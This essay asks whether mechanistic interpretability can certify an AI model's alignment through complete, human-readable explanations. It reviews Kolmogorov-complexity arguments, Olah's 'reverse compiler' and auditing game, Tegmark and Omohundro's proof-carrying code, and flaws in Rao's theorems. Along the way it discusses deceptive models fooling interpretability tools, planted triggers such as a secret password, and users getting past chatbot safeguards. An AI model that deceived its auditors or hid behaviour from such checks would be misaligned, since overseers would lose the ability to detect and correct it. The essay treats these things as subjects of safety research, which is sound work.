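# Complexity limits on human-readable explanations of learned algorithms

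## What does the argument say, and what counts as an explanation?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network's weights are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic does. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs score well on a large body of examples, and then they freeze the weights. Here, a model is a trained network with its weights fixed, which makes it a function f that gives one output f(x) for each input x. For a chatbot, that output is a probability for every possible next word, and the random choice of a word comes afterwards. The procedure encoded in the weights is called a learned algorithm. Nobody wrote it, and people cannot tell what it is just by reading a list of the weights.

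Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that examines a model's weights and internal activity to learn how it computes its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural study, which records a model's outputs on a finite set of test inputs and treats the inside as a black box. The most ambitious researchers in the field want the complete algorithm in a form that people can follow, because they think only a full account can rule out hidden failures. Some hope to write that account as ordinary computer code and check it for dangerous behaviour. These hopes rest on the belief that learned algorithms "admit some level of human-understandable description", which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the field's informal working assumptions.

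Critics doubt that this holds for capable models, at least if the description has to be complete. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Capable behaviour depends on a great deal of detail.
2. An explanation that is valid in all circumstances must contain that detail.
3. People can check only short explanations.
4. So no explanation that people can check certifies a capable model in all circumstances.

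Certifying a model means showing, by steps that someone else can check, that it has a stated property. The argument is about explanations that are both short and complete, and it does not rule out partial explanations, even very useful ones.

### From terabytes to a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from file sizes in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the online outlet AI Frontiers in May 2025. They put the weights of an advanced model in the terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that a description of the model's behaviour could be compressed by a factor of a billion or more. If it could, they add, engineers could perhaps have built a far smaller model. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could decide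 whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

They then ask what the reduction throws away. One can compress a model a good deal by keeping its main features, but the loss falls on edge cases, the rare inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle these inputs, and that edge cases are often where the risks lie. A summary could then be right about nearly everything and wrong about the inputs that a safety inspector most needs to know about. (They would rather study models from the top down, through higher-level patterns.)

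Six years earlier, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) made a similar argument about individual decisions by very advanced systems. He imagines a mortgage lender whose network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that names only the top one or two facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other facts also counted and might have changed the outcome. Listing all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate, but it would just copy the model.

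Yampolskiy's second line of thought treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a forced checkmate in twelve moves would justify a chess program's loss of its queen. But proofs can be arbitrarily long, and some are too long for any person to read through and check each step. Rewriting a network as a giant tree of "if" statements would not help, since the result would be what Yampolskiy calls "human-readable not human-understandable". A shorter version of the paper, Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, which goes well beyond the support offered. Yampolskiy relies on a counting argument that no lossless compression method can shorten every possible string of bits. This implies that some strings resist compression, but not that a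 trained model is one of them.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes explanations as lossy compression, like an image file that drops fine detail to save space, because anything short of a full list of the model's parameters and internal activity leaves something out. Researchers found early on, and have confirmed in several settings, that too much information overwhelms users and spoils an explanation. A useful explanation can therefore hold only so much, and if its form stays the same, the compression ratio has to rise as models grow. Pictures raise the limit somewhat, since they can carry more than text for the same effort. Sarkar, too, writes mostly about single predictions, and is not much alarmed, arguing that most uses of most models are mundane and can do without an explanation. That argument does not help people who have to certify a model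 for a use where failure would be a disaster.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports a common form of the objection: as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we made, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists seem undaunted. This is a good reason to try, but it does not answer the point about length, since biologists do not promise a complete account of an organism that fits on a page. Barez and colleagues say that mapping a network onto a model that people can interpret is "inherently lossy" and that nobody knows how much it discards, yet they describe the incompleteness of present explanations as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier. These claims are compatible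 only if what is lost does not matter for the explanation's purpose.

### How long is the shortest description?

File size is a poor measure of detail. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million digits, yet the one-line program "print 01 a million times" describes it completely. If each of the two million digits is instead chosen by a coin toss, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it.

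Kolmogorov complexity expresses the difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) sets out its main properties. The choice of programming language hardly matters, because translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. Most strings are close to incompressible. There are $2^n$ strings of n bits and far fewer short programs, so the share of strings with $K(x) < n - k$ is below $2^{-k}$. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. No program can compute K(x) for every x. A file compressor gives an upper limit on K(x), but it does not show whether a much shorter program exists.

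The definition also applies to a model f, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every allowed input x. The file of weights and the code that runs the network together form one such program, so K(f) is at most their combined length and may be much smaller. Sarkar mentions the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. Matching performance is a weaker requirement than computing the same function, but the example shows that a count of weights establishes little about K(f).

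This leaves a gap in the argument from terabytes. File size gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest complete description, but the critics need a lower bound. Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark that a short description would have allowed a more efficient model only partly fills the gap, because a short program can be very slow. A fairly short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it. Engineers might therefore need an enormous network for speed even where a short description exists.

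### Explaining a model and certifying a property

Researchers disagree about what an explanation is. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation of a function f as another function g that approximates f and that people find interpretable, and then replaces "interpretable" with a limit on length, K(g) ≤ k. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) likewise splits the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, and treats the search for a good one as a constrained optimisation problem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also requires explanations in this field to be falsifiable, and to be causal and mechanistic, so that they identify what inside the network produces the behaviour.

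The stricter definition is reasonable, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways internally, so a function g that matches f may reveal nothing about how f works. The choice of definition matters less for the argument about length. If an account of the mechanism determines the model's output on every input, it also describes the function f, so it cannot be shorter than K(f), up to a fixed number of bits. The second premise is about completely faithful explanations, meaning those that agree with the model on every input.

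Certifying a system is a different task, which begins with a specification, a precise statement of the property that the system must have. A certificate is an argument, checkable step by step, that the system meets the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases an approach to safety on specifications, certificates and a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. One of its example specifications is that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. To prove that a system meets this specification, somebody would first have to define harm and causation formally, which is hard.

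A certificate can establish one property of a model and leave everything else about it unexplained. The argument goes from premises about explaining a model to a conclusion about certifying one. That conclusion follows only if a certificate must contain a completely faithful explanation, and none of the informal versions includes a defense of this assumption.

### Description, proof, checking and understanding

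In this debate, "long" can refer to four quantities: the length of a system's description, the length of a proof about the system, the time it takes to check the proof, and the effort a person needs to understand it. In some mathematical cases, one of these is small while another is very large.

One example is a problem that can be stated in a sentence: can the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$? Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the answer is no. Their search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They also extracted a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate, about 3,000 times smaller, from which anyone can rebuild the full proof.

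*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a rerun in which a checking program, itself proved correct, went through a reconstructed proof in a million separate cases. Checking the cases took 2,608 days of processor time, compared with 508 to find the reconstructed proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro rely on the usual expectation that proofs are much harder to find than to verify, which did not hold here. Their main point still stands. They argue that people need not read or understand the proof as long as they understand the specification and the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Some human judgement is still needed, because the check of the 2016 proof settles the original problem only if the mathematicians correctly translated that problem into the logical formula that the computer worked on.

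Proving something about an object can take a long proof even when the object has a short description. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a small table of rules. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take, from a blank tape, before it halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) establishes that it is 47,176,870. Each machine's table has ten entries, yet the computer-checked proof had to decide whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. A person can read such a table in a minute and still not know whether the machine will halt. Someone who translated a model into short, clean code could have the same problem. Conversely, a model with a trillion weights may have a vast description, but if its last step caps every output at 10, the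 proof that no output exceeds 10 takes one line.

The sources disagree about how Kolmogorov complexity relates to human effort. Rao takes K(g) to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand g. Yampolskiy quotes earlier work which holds that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not the difficulty of understanding it. The second view is more convincing, because the shortest program for a task often relies on obscure tricks, and a version ten times as long, with sensible names and comments, is easier to follow. Yampolskiy also cites a proposal to measure difficulty by how long people spend inspecting a program. "Short" in the third premise is therefore a rough stand-in for "possible to understand in the time available".

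### On average and on every input

The phrase "in all circumstances" matters just as much. Rao separates two ways of measuring how far an explanation g departs from a model f. Let d(f(x), g(x)) be the distance between their outputs on input x. The expected error is the average of this distance, weighted by a probability distribution D that gives each input x a probability D(x):

$$\text{expected error} = \sum_x D(x)\, d(f(x), g(x))$$

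The worst-case error is the largest distance on any input (strictly, the least upper bound):

$$\text{worst-case error} = \sup_x d(f(x), g(x))$$

Suppose a model has a billion equally likely inputs, d is 0 where the model's and the explanation's outputs agree and 1 where they differ, and the explanation is wrong on a single input. The expected error is one in a billion, but the worst-case error is 1, the maximum. The explanation would be excellent for most scientific purposes but would offer little protection against an attacker searching for that input. Because the average error can never exceed the worst-case error, a worst-case guarantee also covers the average, but the reverse does not hold.

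An average also depends on the distribution D, which can change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. This record is evidence of a failure rate below one in a million miles only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that ChatGPT was tested for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. More testing cannot rule out such failures, because a prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$ forms. A worst-case guarantee needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

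### What each premise depends on

The second and third premises together count against the plan to turn a model into readable code and inspect it for bad aims, because the code would have to be both complete and short enough to read. The first premise is that capable behaviour needs a lot of detail. Whether it does depends on where the length of a model's description comes from, and on whether most of that length is knowledge of the world that can be separated from the model's aims. Theorems about Kolmogorov complexity bear on the second premise, since they address whether a shorter description can match a model on every input. Experiments that try to turn actual models into programs test the first two premises.

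The third premise matters much less if machines can check long explanations for people. The step to the conclusion depends on whether a certificate must describe the whole model, how long the certificate can get, and whether understanding a model shortens the proof about it. Even if every step holds, the conclusion rules out only complete certification by explanations that people can check. Incomplete explanations may still support weaker claims about a model's alignment.

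## How was turning a model into code supposed to show that it is aligned?

People usually call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals its developers intended. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment, since a model with other goals could pass the same tests and act on those goals later. Some researchers therefore hoped to find the goals by reading the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests that a full account of the model could be as explicit as pseudocode, an informal program written for human readers.

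The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes a procedure that analyses a network and prints pseudocode for how it makes decisions. The post credits the proposal to Daniel Filan, who published it in 2018. In a later, more ambitious version, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped that people would read the code. In another, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wanted machines to prove theorems about it.

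### Olah's reverse compiler

A compiler translates code that people write into machine instructions that people can hardly read. Chris Olah imagined reversing this process to turn a network into understandable code. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) after long conversations with Olah, who confirmed in the comments that the account was pretty accurate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the model and people could still understand it. Olah thought this was possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, which are internal signals for things that people can name, such as a curve or a dog's ear. With enough effort, he thought, researchers could inspect every neuron,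 the small unit from which networks are made.

The Linux kernel runs to tens of millions of lines. No programmer knows all of it, and thousands of people maintain it by each knowing a part. Olah's plan therefore needs an explanation that divides into parts different people can check separately, not one that fits in one person's head. Reducing a terabyte of weights to that much code, roughly a gigabyte of text, would also compress it by a factor of only about a thousand, much less than the factor of a billion that Hendrycks and Hiscott find implausible.

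Being able to read a program is not enough to know that it is safe. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Ben Pace wrote that such a codebase would be incredibly useful, but pointed out that systems are typically very hard to secure if nobody built security into them from the start.

Olah expected the main benefit to come from auditing. Before releasing a model, developers would use interpretability tools to see what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous proxy, a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, they would discard the model and train another. His team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance to make it label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that skill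 at this game would carry over to finding alignment failures. Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

The tools could also let developers reward a model during training for how it reached an answer, as well as for the answer itself. But this could produce a model that only looks good when examined with the tools. A more radical option is "microscope AI", in which people train a model to make predictions, then extract what it has learned and act on that themselves, so the model never acts. Olah agreed that microscope AI would probably lose out commercially to AI agents.

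### Would stronger models be easier to read?

Whether this is practical depends on how fast the work grows as models improve. Olah drew a curve of interpretability against model strength. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In linear regression, for example, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight shows how much its input counts. Interpretability falls as models get more complicated because, in Olah's theory, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and interpretability rises again. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. He expected interpretability to keep rising until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which they would shift to concepts that are still crisp but increasingly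 alien.

Hubinger suspected that the final decline comes from relying on a human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid it. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019) reports that Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also thought AI systems would become more interpretable as they became more powerful.

A comparison of two image classifiers is weak evidence for the curve. Even if the curve is right, a model could have ten million crisp concepts, and its full description would still be long. In a later review of Hubinger's post, Filan liked the general direction but pointed out that a network may use concepts people could easily understand and still be built so that people cannot recover them. For example, neuroscientists struggle to reconstruct human concepts from the wiring of a brain, even though humans find those concepts easy. Olah's team had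 by then published detailed accounts of parts of a vision model, but they had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that method to scale.

Filan also proposed the board game Go as a test. Programs stronger than the best humans had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from watching their moves. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside the programs. It was not even clear whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out.

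Olah had a partial answer to such doubts. Critics, he wrote, tend to accept the progress on vision models but predict failure for models that plan, use language or are very large. He thought this reasonable and accepted that the work might stop making progress. But he recalled that in 2013 many people thought it was impossible to really understand vision models too. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, but it gives much less support to the hope for a complete account, because the progress he had in mind was on parts of models.

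### Learning with a network, running something else

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan in *Provably safe systems* starts from the difference between training a network and running it. A network's outputs change smoothly as its weights change, so a training procedure can calculate how to adjust each weight to improve the score. Ordinary programs can't be improved this way, because changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it and the set of possible programs to search is exponentially large. Once training ends, however, the network is just one of several ways to organise a large parallel computation. The power of neural networks, they write, comes from "differentiability, not from their inscrutability".

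Proponents of this approach conclude that powerful deployed systems should generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. Developers would train a network, extract what it had learned, write this as ordinary software and run that instead of the network. The software would be "proof-carrying code", an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, meaning that it would come with a formal proof that running it satisfies a given specification. Powerful hardware would run only software with such a proof.

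Producing the code takes four steps.

1. **Discover the algorithm and the knowledge it needs.** Machine learning is already better at this than people for many tasks, such as translation, but it leaves the result inside a black box.
2. **Write the specification.** Humans keep this job, with AI helping them to make sure that nothing desirable is missing.
3. **Generate the code.** It must do what the network does and also meet the specification.
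4. **Prove that the code meets the specification.** Tegmark and Omohundro think it is often better to produce the code and the proof together than one after the other.

For the third step, a language model could write its own knowledge out as code, as scientists do when they turn their sense of how objects fall into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a system may need human-level intelligence to do this for everything it knows, in which case the method would become available only after the danger had arrived. Alternatively, researchers could give a separate AI full access to the trained network and have it do the interpretability work. To measure progress, Tegmark and Omohundro propose puzzles with known answers. For example, researchers could train a network on lists before and after a standard sorting program has sorted them, then test whether an automated tool can recover that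 program or an equivalent one from the weights.

The fourth step is a search problem, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The search becomes far easier if a proof splits into parts. If a proof has 2n symbols, each with two possibilities, finding its two halves separately reduces the number of candidates from $2^{2n}$ to $2^n + 2^n$. For n = 20, the number drops from about a trillion to about two million. Well-written software suits this approach because it consists of small functions that a prover can handle one at a time. A tangled translation of a network might not split so neatly, so tidy code may matter even when no human reads it. People have completed the whole process by hand for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan.

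Tegmark and Omohundro give mechanistic interpretability three goals, which are to diagnose trustworthiness, to improve it and to guarantee it. Olah's audits serve diagnosis, and his feedback during training serves improvement. For a guarantee, they think the tools must convert what the network has learned into verified code.

They also argue that this should not reduce performance. Conventional software can run in parallel on the same chips, and older methods even beat networks at some basic tasks, such as interpolation (estimating values between known points) in a few dimensions. This is the weakest part of the proposal. Their plan needs a program that is as fast and capable as the network but much easier to prove things about. They reject networks because the insides look too messy to verify easily, but any program that does the job equally well might be just as messy.

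The argument that safety requires proof rests on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. It implies that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, then there is some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary might find. But the theorem puts no useful limit on the length of the proof. For a finite machine, a list of every possible state and what happens next would be a proof, but for any real computer the list would be too long for anyone to finish writing.

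### What each plan needs

Both plans need a faithful translation of the model, a result that a person or machine can check, and a statement of what "aligned" means, but to very different degrees.

Under Olah's plan, developers keep using the model and treat the code as evidence about it, so the audit can miss problems wherever the two differ. Tegmark and Omohundro would run the code instead of the model. A bad translation could then make the product worse, but the proof would still hold because it is about the program that actually runs. Filan had suggested a similar precaution, that developers should deploy the readable version if it differs slightly from the original network. Replacing the model makes the argument that an explanation must contain every detail of it much weaker. Developers can leave out whatever they can't translate, but it is unclear how much capability the program would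 lose.

Olah's method of checking requires people who understand the code, while Tegmark and Omohundro's requires only a machine that can verify a proof. However, a prover needs an exact definition of "aligned", whereas Olah's auditors could work without a formal one, provided that they would recognise a dangerous goal when they saw it.

### Identical, or close enough?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in AI safety debates, asked under Hubinger's post whether "faithful" code had to give identical outputs or only capture the important elements. Dai thought identical outputs were impossible, because networks work with continuous quantities and readable code like the Linux kernel is discrete. Dai could not see how the looser version would work either.

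Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied that exact agreement is nearly impossible simply because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary. The team wanted "effectively identical" behaviour. Goh's working definition was that a readable network could replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. Researchers could round weights or delete those that made no difference to accuracy, but they were not looking for a mere approximation. Goh also did not see continuous quantities as a barrier, since people understand many numerical algorithms, including hand-designed ones for matching features between photographs.

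This definition is problematic because accuracy is an average. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on up to 20% of them if their mistakes fall on different images. Goh surely had a closer match in mind, but an audit for rare, deliberate misbehaviour needs a worst-case guarantee, which an accuracy score cannot give.

Dai also asked whether decompiling a toy network of perhaps 100 neurons would be a sensible first test. Goh answered that the team was already making progress on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

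### Would anyone be able to read it?

A faithful translation might still be unreadable. In response to Filan's proposal, Dai observed that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's, especially when that person cared about something other than clarity. Dai guessed that a human-level system trained only for capability would translate into so many modules, with so many interactions, that no team could follow them. Training for both capability and clarity would be much harder, perhaps impossible. Filan hoped that rewarding some simple, measurable quantity during training that tends to make networks understandable would be enough, but had not yet shown that such a quantity exists.

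Dai was equally doubtful about using the code to give feedback during training. Under this approach, people would read the decompiled model, mark what they disliked, train a little more and read it again. Dai called this "programming by nudging" and thought it was a very inefficient way to write a program.

Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, made a more detailed case against reverse-engineering a whole model. Researchers can show that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and can explain how the network computes this. They find it much harder to show that other neurons do *not* detect curves, and usually resort to experiments, such as switching those neurons off and checking what the network still recognises. This is a problem for an audit, because the auditor wants to establish a negative claim, that no part of the model does anything dangerous.

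An optimist might hope to explain a network by working outwards from the parts already understood. Curve detectors would help explain detectors of nose shape, other detectors would help explain those of fur texture, and eventually the account would reach the choice between "dog" and "cat". Steiner objects that "neural networks leak". Many parts connect weakly to many others, and these weak connections matter for performance. The main flows of information are modified by smaller adjustments, which are modified by still smaller ones. Steiner predicts that if researchers used their finished diagram to swap the network's perception of dogs and cats, the swap would be brittle, because some information would travel by routes missing from the diagram. An audit based on such a diagram would be best at catching the biggest and most obvious problems, and would give no assurance about the small adjustments.

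Steiner would rather have good abstract arguments about a system's alignment before training starts, and then use interpretability to check the details those arguments depend on. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, particularly praised this suggestion.

The commenter beren agreed that nobody will understand every circuit of a world-changing model in time, but thought that understanding some of them could be more useful than Steiner allowed. Perhaps 20% of the circuits account for 80% of what the model does. Beren argued that behaviour such as deception must involve large-scale coordination across the network, so it should show up among these main circuits. Automated tools could also search for suspicious parts, so that people would have much less to inspect.

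Steiner replied that the 80% figure is misleading. Developers score a language model by its loss, which measures how improbable the model rated each word that actually came next and can be stated as an average number of bits per word. A few circuits may account for most of the reduction in loss, but a lot of important thinking goes into the last 0.01 bits. If a skill matters for only one word in a thousand, but makes the right word about a thousand times more likely there, it saves about ten bits on that word, or an average of 0.01 bits per word. An ability that determines whether a proof is valid or a plan succeeds could therefore look negligible when measured by loss.

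Steiner's reply is strong against the 80% figure but does not fully answer the argument that deception needs a lot of machinery. Sustained deception probably does, because it involves tracking what other people know and planning ahead. But an honest model needs most of the same machinery to teach, negotiate or write a novel. A deceptive model could differ from an honest one only slightly in how it uses that machinery, and Steiner expects researchers to miss small differences.

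### Names, and the things they stand for

Readable code owes much of its clarity to names. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, another forum post, illustrates this with a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand because of its words. If random strings replace them, the mathematics stays the same, but the reader can no longer tell what the diagram describes. Code extracted from a network would come without trustworthy names, so someone would have to work out what each variable stands for, as researchers already have to do with neurons.

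In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that five unlabelled numbers are clearly easier to interpret than five thousand, but if one method needs a trillion and the other a quadrillion, people can understand neither. In a forum exchange in November 2024, Byrnes compared an image classifier of 100 million weights with a Python version that had five million lines and a million nonsense variable names. Byrnes granted that the Python would be less inscrutable, but not hugely so. The reply was that code is discrete, which makes it easier to prove things about, and that software could rewrite it into a clearer form without changing what it does.

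That reply helps Tegmark and Omohundro more than Olah, because a proof checker can work without meaningful variable names. But writing the specification still requires knowing what some variables mean. To prove that a system never harms a person, somebody has to know which of the million variables represent people.

*Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (Mayer, 2023) responds to a talk in which Tegmark presented the plan. Mayer's main worry is that proving a program correct requires a formal specification of what it should do. Tegmark's example was a network that had learned to add. A tool extracts the algorithm as a Python program, and a prover then shows that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Mayer asks how anyone could prove this without already knowing what addition is. Addition is easy to specify, because two rules, a + 0 = a and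 a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1, determine the sum of any two whole numbers, and Mayer expects specifications to be shorter than programs on average. Chess and other closed worlds are also manageable. But a rule against killing humans is as hard to formalise as the harm example from Dalrymple and colleagues, and Mayer points out that nobody knows even how to refer to a human in a specification. People use machine learning mostly for tasks that they cannot define this exactly.

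Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the difficulty and suggest starting with properties that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Proofs of such properties would be valuable, and some would limit the damage a misaligned system could do, but they would not show that the system's goals are the intended ones.

Mayer's last example is a program with a proof that it always halts within a day. When its owner runs it, it exploits a bug in Linux, rewrites itself and keeps running. The proof was valid, but it covered only the program. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan addresses this by also verifying the operating system and the hardware. The proof would then depend on how well a mathematical model of a chip matches the physical chip, and Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such models among the problems still to solve.

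## Can a shorter description match a model on every input?

A translation of a model into code has to be much shorter than the weights, or people gain little from reading it. Two papers offer theorems that seem to show that code this short can't match the model on every input. Rao compares the complexity of an explanation with the complexity of the model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider how well the model performs.

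### The complexity gap

Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, which has a three-line proof, states that an explanation g must differ from the model f on at least one input if its Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is well below K(f).

1. Suppose that g agrees with f on every input. Then g and f are the same function.
2. The shortest program for g, which has K(g) bits, therefore also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g).
3. This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is less than K(f), so g differs from f somewhere.

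The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K(f). Rao concludes that nobody can perfectly explain a model with a representation simpler than the model itself. This is true only if "the model itself" means its shortest program, because an exact description could still be a thousand times shorter than the file of weights.

The theorem also does not determine how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. For example, a model might refuse every request unless the input is one randomly chosen 128-bit password. An exact description has to contain the password, so it is about 128 bits longer than the program "always refuse", but the two differ on only one of $2^{128}$ inputs. By contrast, "return 0" and "return the first bit of the input" are almost equally short, and they disagree on half of all inputs. The difference in length is therefore a poor guide to the number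 of mistakes. It also gives no indication of their importance, since a mistake on one input could be harmless, or that input could be the password an auditor is looking for.

Rao uses the theorem to show that the explanation's worst-case error is at least the smallest amount by which any single output could change. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means the explanation is wrong on at least one input. For a chatbot, which outputs a list of probabilities, that smallest change may be a rounding error in the last digit of one probability.

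Rao also states that such an explanation has an average error above zero under any distribution of inputs. This is false if the distribution gives some inputs a probability of zero. For example, "always refuse" has an average error of zero if the password never comes up.

### Smooth functions

Rao tries to work out how long an explanation must be for a given error when a model's outputs change gradually. The inputs are lists of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of d pixels. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L times r.

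The upper bound comes from a simple construction. Cut the space of inputs into a grid of $m^d$ small cubes and record the function's value at the centre of each. No point in a cube is further than $\sqrt{d}/(2m)$ from the centre, so the recorded value is off by at most $L\sqrt{d}/(2m)$. To keep the error within δ, m has to be at least $L\sqrt{d}/(2\delta)$. For a fixed d, the length of the table is then at most on the order of

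$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

bits. With L = 1 and an error of 0.1, two inputs need 64 cubes and ten inputs need about a trillion. The 784 pixels of a small 28-by-28 image need more than $10^{1682}$.

The upper bound shows that a table of this size is enough, but not that one is necessary, so it doesn't show why models with many inputs are so hard to explain, as Rao suggests it does. For example, an image classifier with a million 32-bit weights is described exactly by those weights, which take up 32 million bits, and the code that runs it. Its shortest explanation cannot be longer than that, however many cubes the grid has.

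To show that long explanations are unavoidable, Rao claims that, for any L-Lipschitz function, an explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least some constant times $L/2^{k/d}$. This lower bound cannot hold for every such function. A function that always returns 0 is L-Lipschitz for every positive L, and the program "return 0" explains it with no error. Excluding flat functions would not help, because the function "L times the first input" changes as fast as the condition allows and also has an exact one-line description.

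The proof contains two mistakes. The Lipschitz condition limits how much a function can vary within a region, but Rao treats this limit as the amount it must vary. Rao also assumes that an explanation of k bits divides the inputs into at most $2^{k+1}$ regions and returns a single value in each, but the very short program "return the first input" can output infinitely many values.

Even if the lower bound were true, it would not confirm the exponential growth with d, as Rao says it does. Solving it for k gives, apart from constants, $k \geq d \log_2(L/\delta)$, which grows roughly in proportion to d. For the 784-pixel image and an error of 0.1, that is about 2,600 bits, or a few lines of text.

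A counting argument gives a correct lower bound for *some* smooth functions. If we again divide the inputs into $m^d$ cubes and place either a peak or a dip of height $L/(2m)$ at the centre of each, we can make $2^{m^d}$ different functions. Any two of them differ by $L/m$ at the centre of some cube, so an explanation with an error below $L/(2m)$ can fit only one of them. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations have $k$ bits or fewer, so most of these functions need about $m^d$ bits. With $L = 1$, an error of 0.1 and ten input variables, $m$ can be 4, which gives about a million bits.

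The exponential growth therefore does occur for functions made of unrelated bumps. When d is large, networks of ordinary size cannot compute most of these functions, because a network's weights describe the function it computes, and most of these functions need a longer description. The bound applies to smooth functions in general and gives no reason to think that any particular trained model is hard to describe.

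### Random functions

Rao's strongest claim about error concerns random functions, where a coin toss decides the yes-or-no answer for each of the $2^n$ inputs of n bits. Rao states that, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, every explanation of up to about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. If so, a description even a few per cent shorter than the full table of answers would have an error of at least 25%.

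A simple explanation can store the first 60% of the table and answer "no" for every other input. The stored part is always right, and the guesses are wrong about half the time, so the total error is about 20%. For n = 20, the full table has 1,048,576 bits, and this explanation takes about 629,000 bits plus a short program. That is far below Rao's limit, with less error than the supposed minimum.

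The flaw is in the step that combines many small probabilities. Rao first fixes one explanation g and shows that the chance of its matching a random function on more than three quarters of the inputs is at most

$$e^{-2^n/8} \approx 2^{-0.18 \times 2^n}.$$

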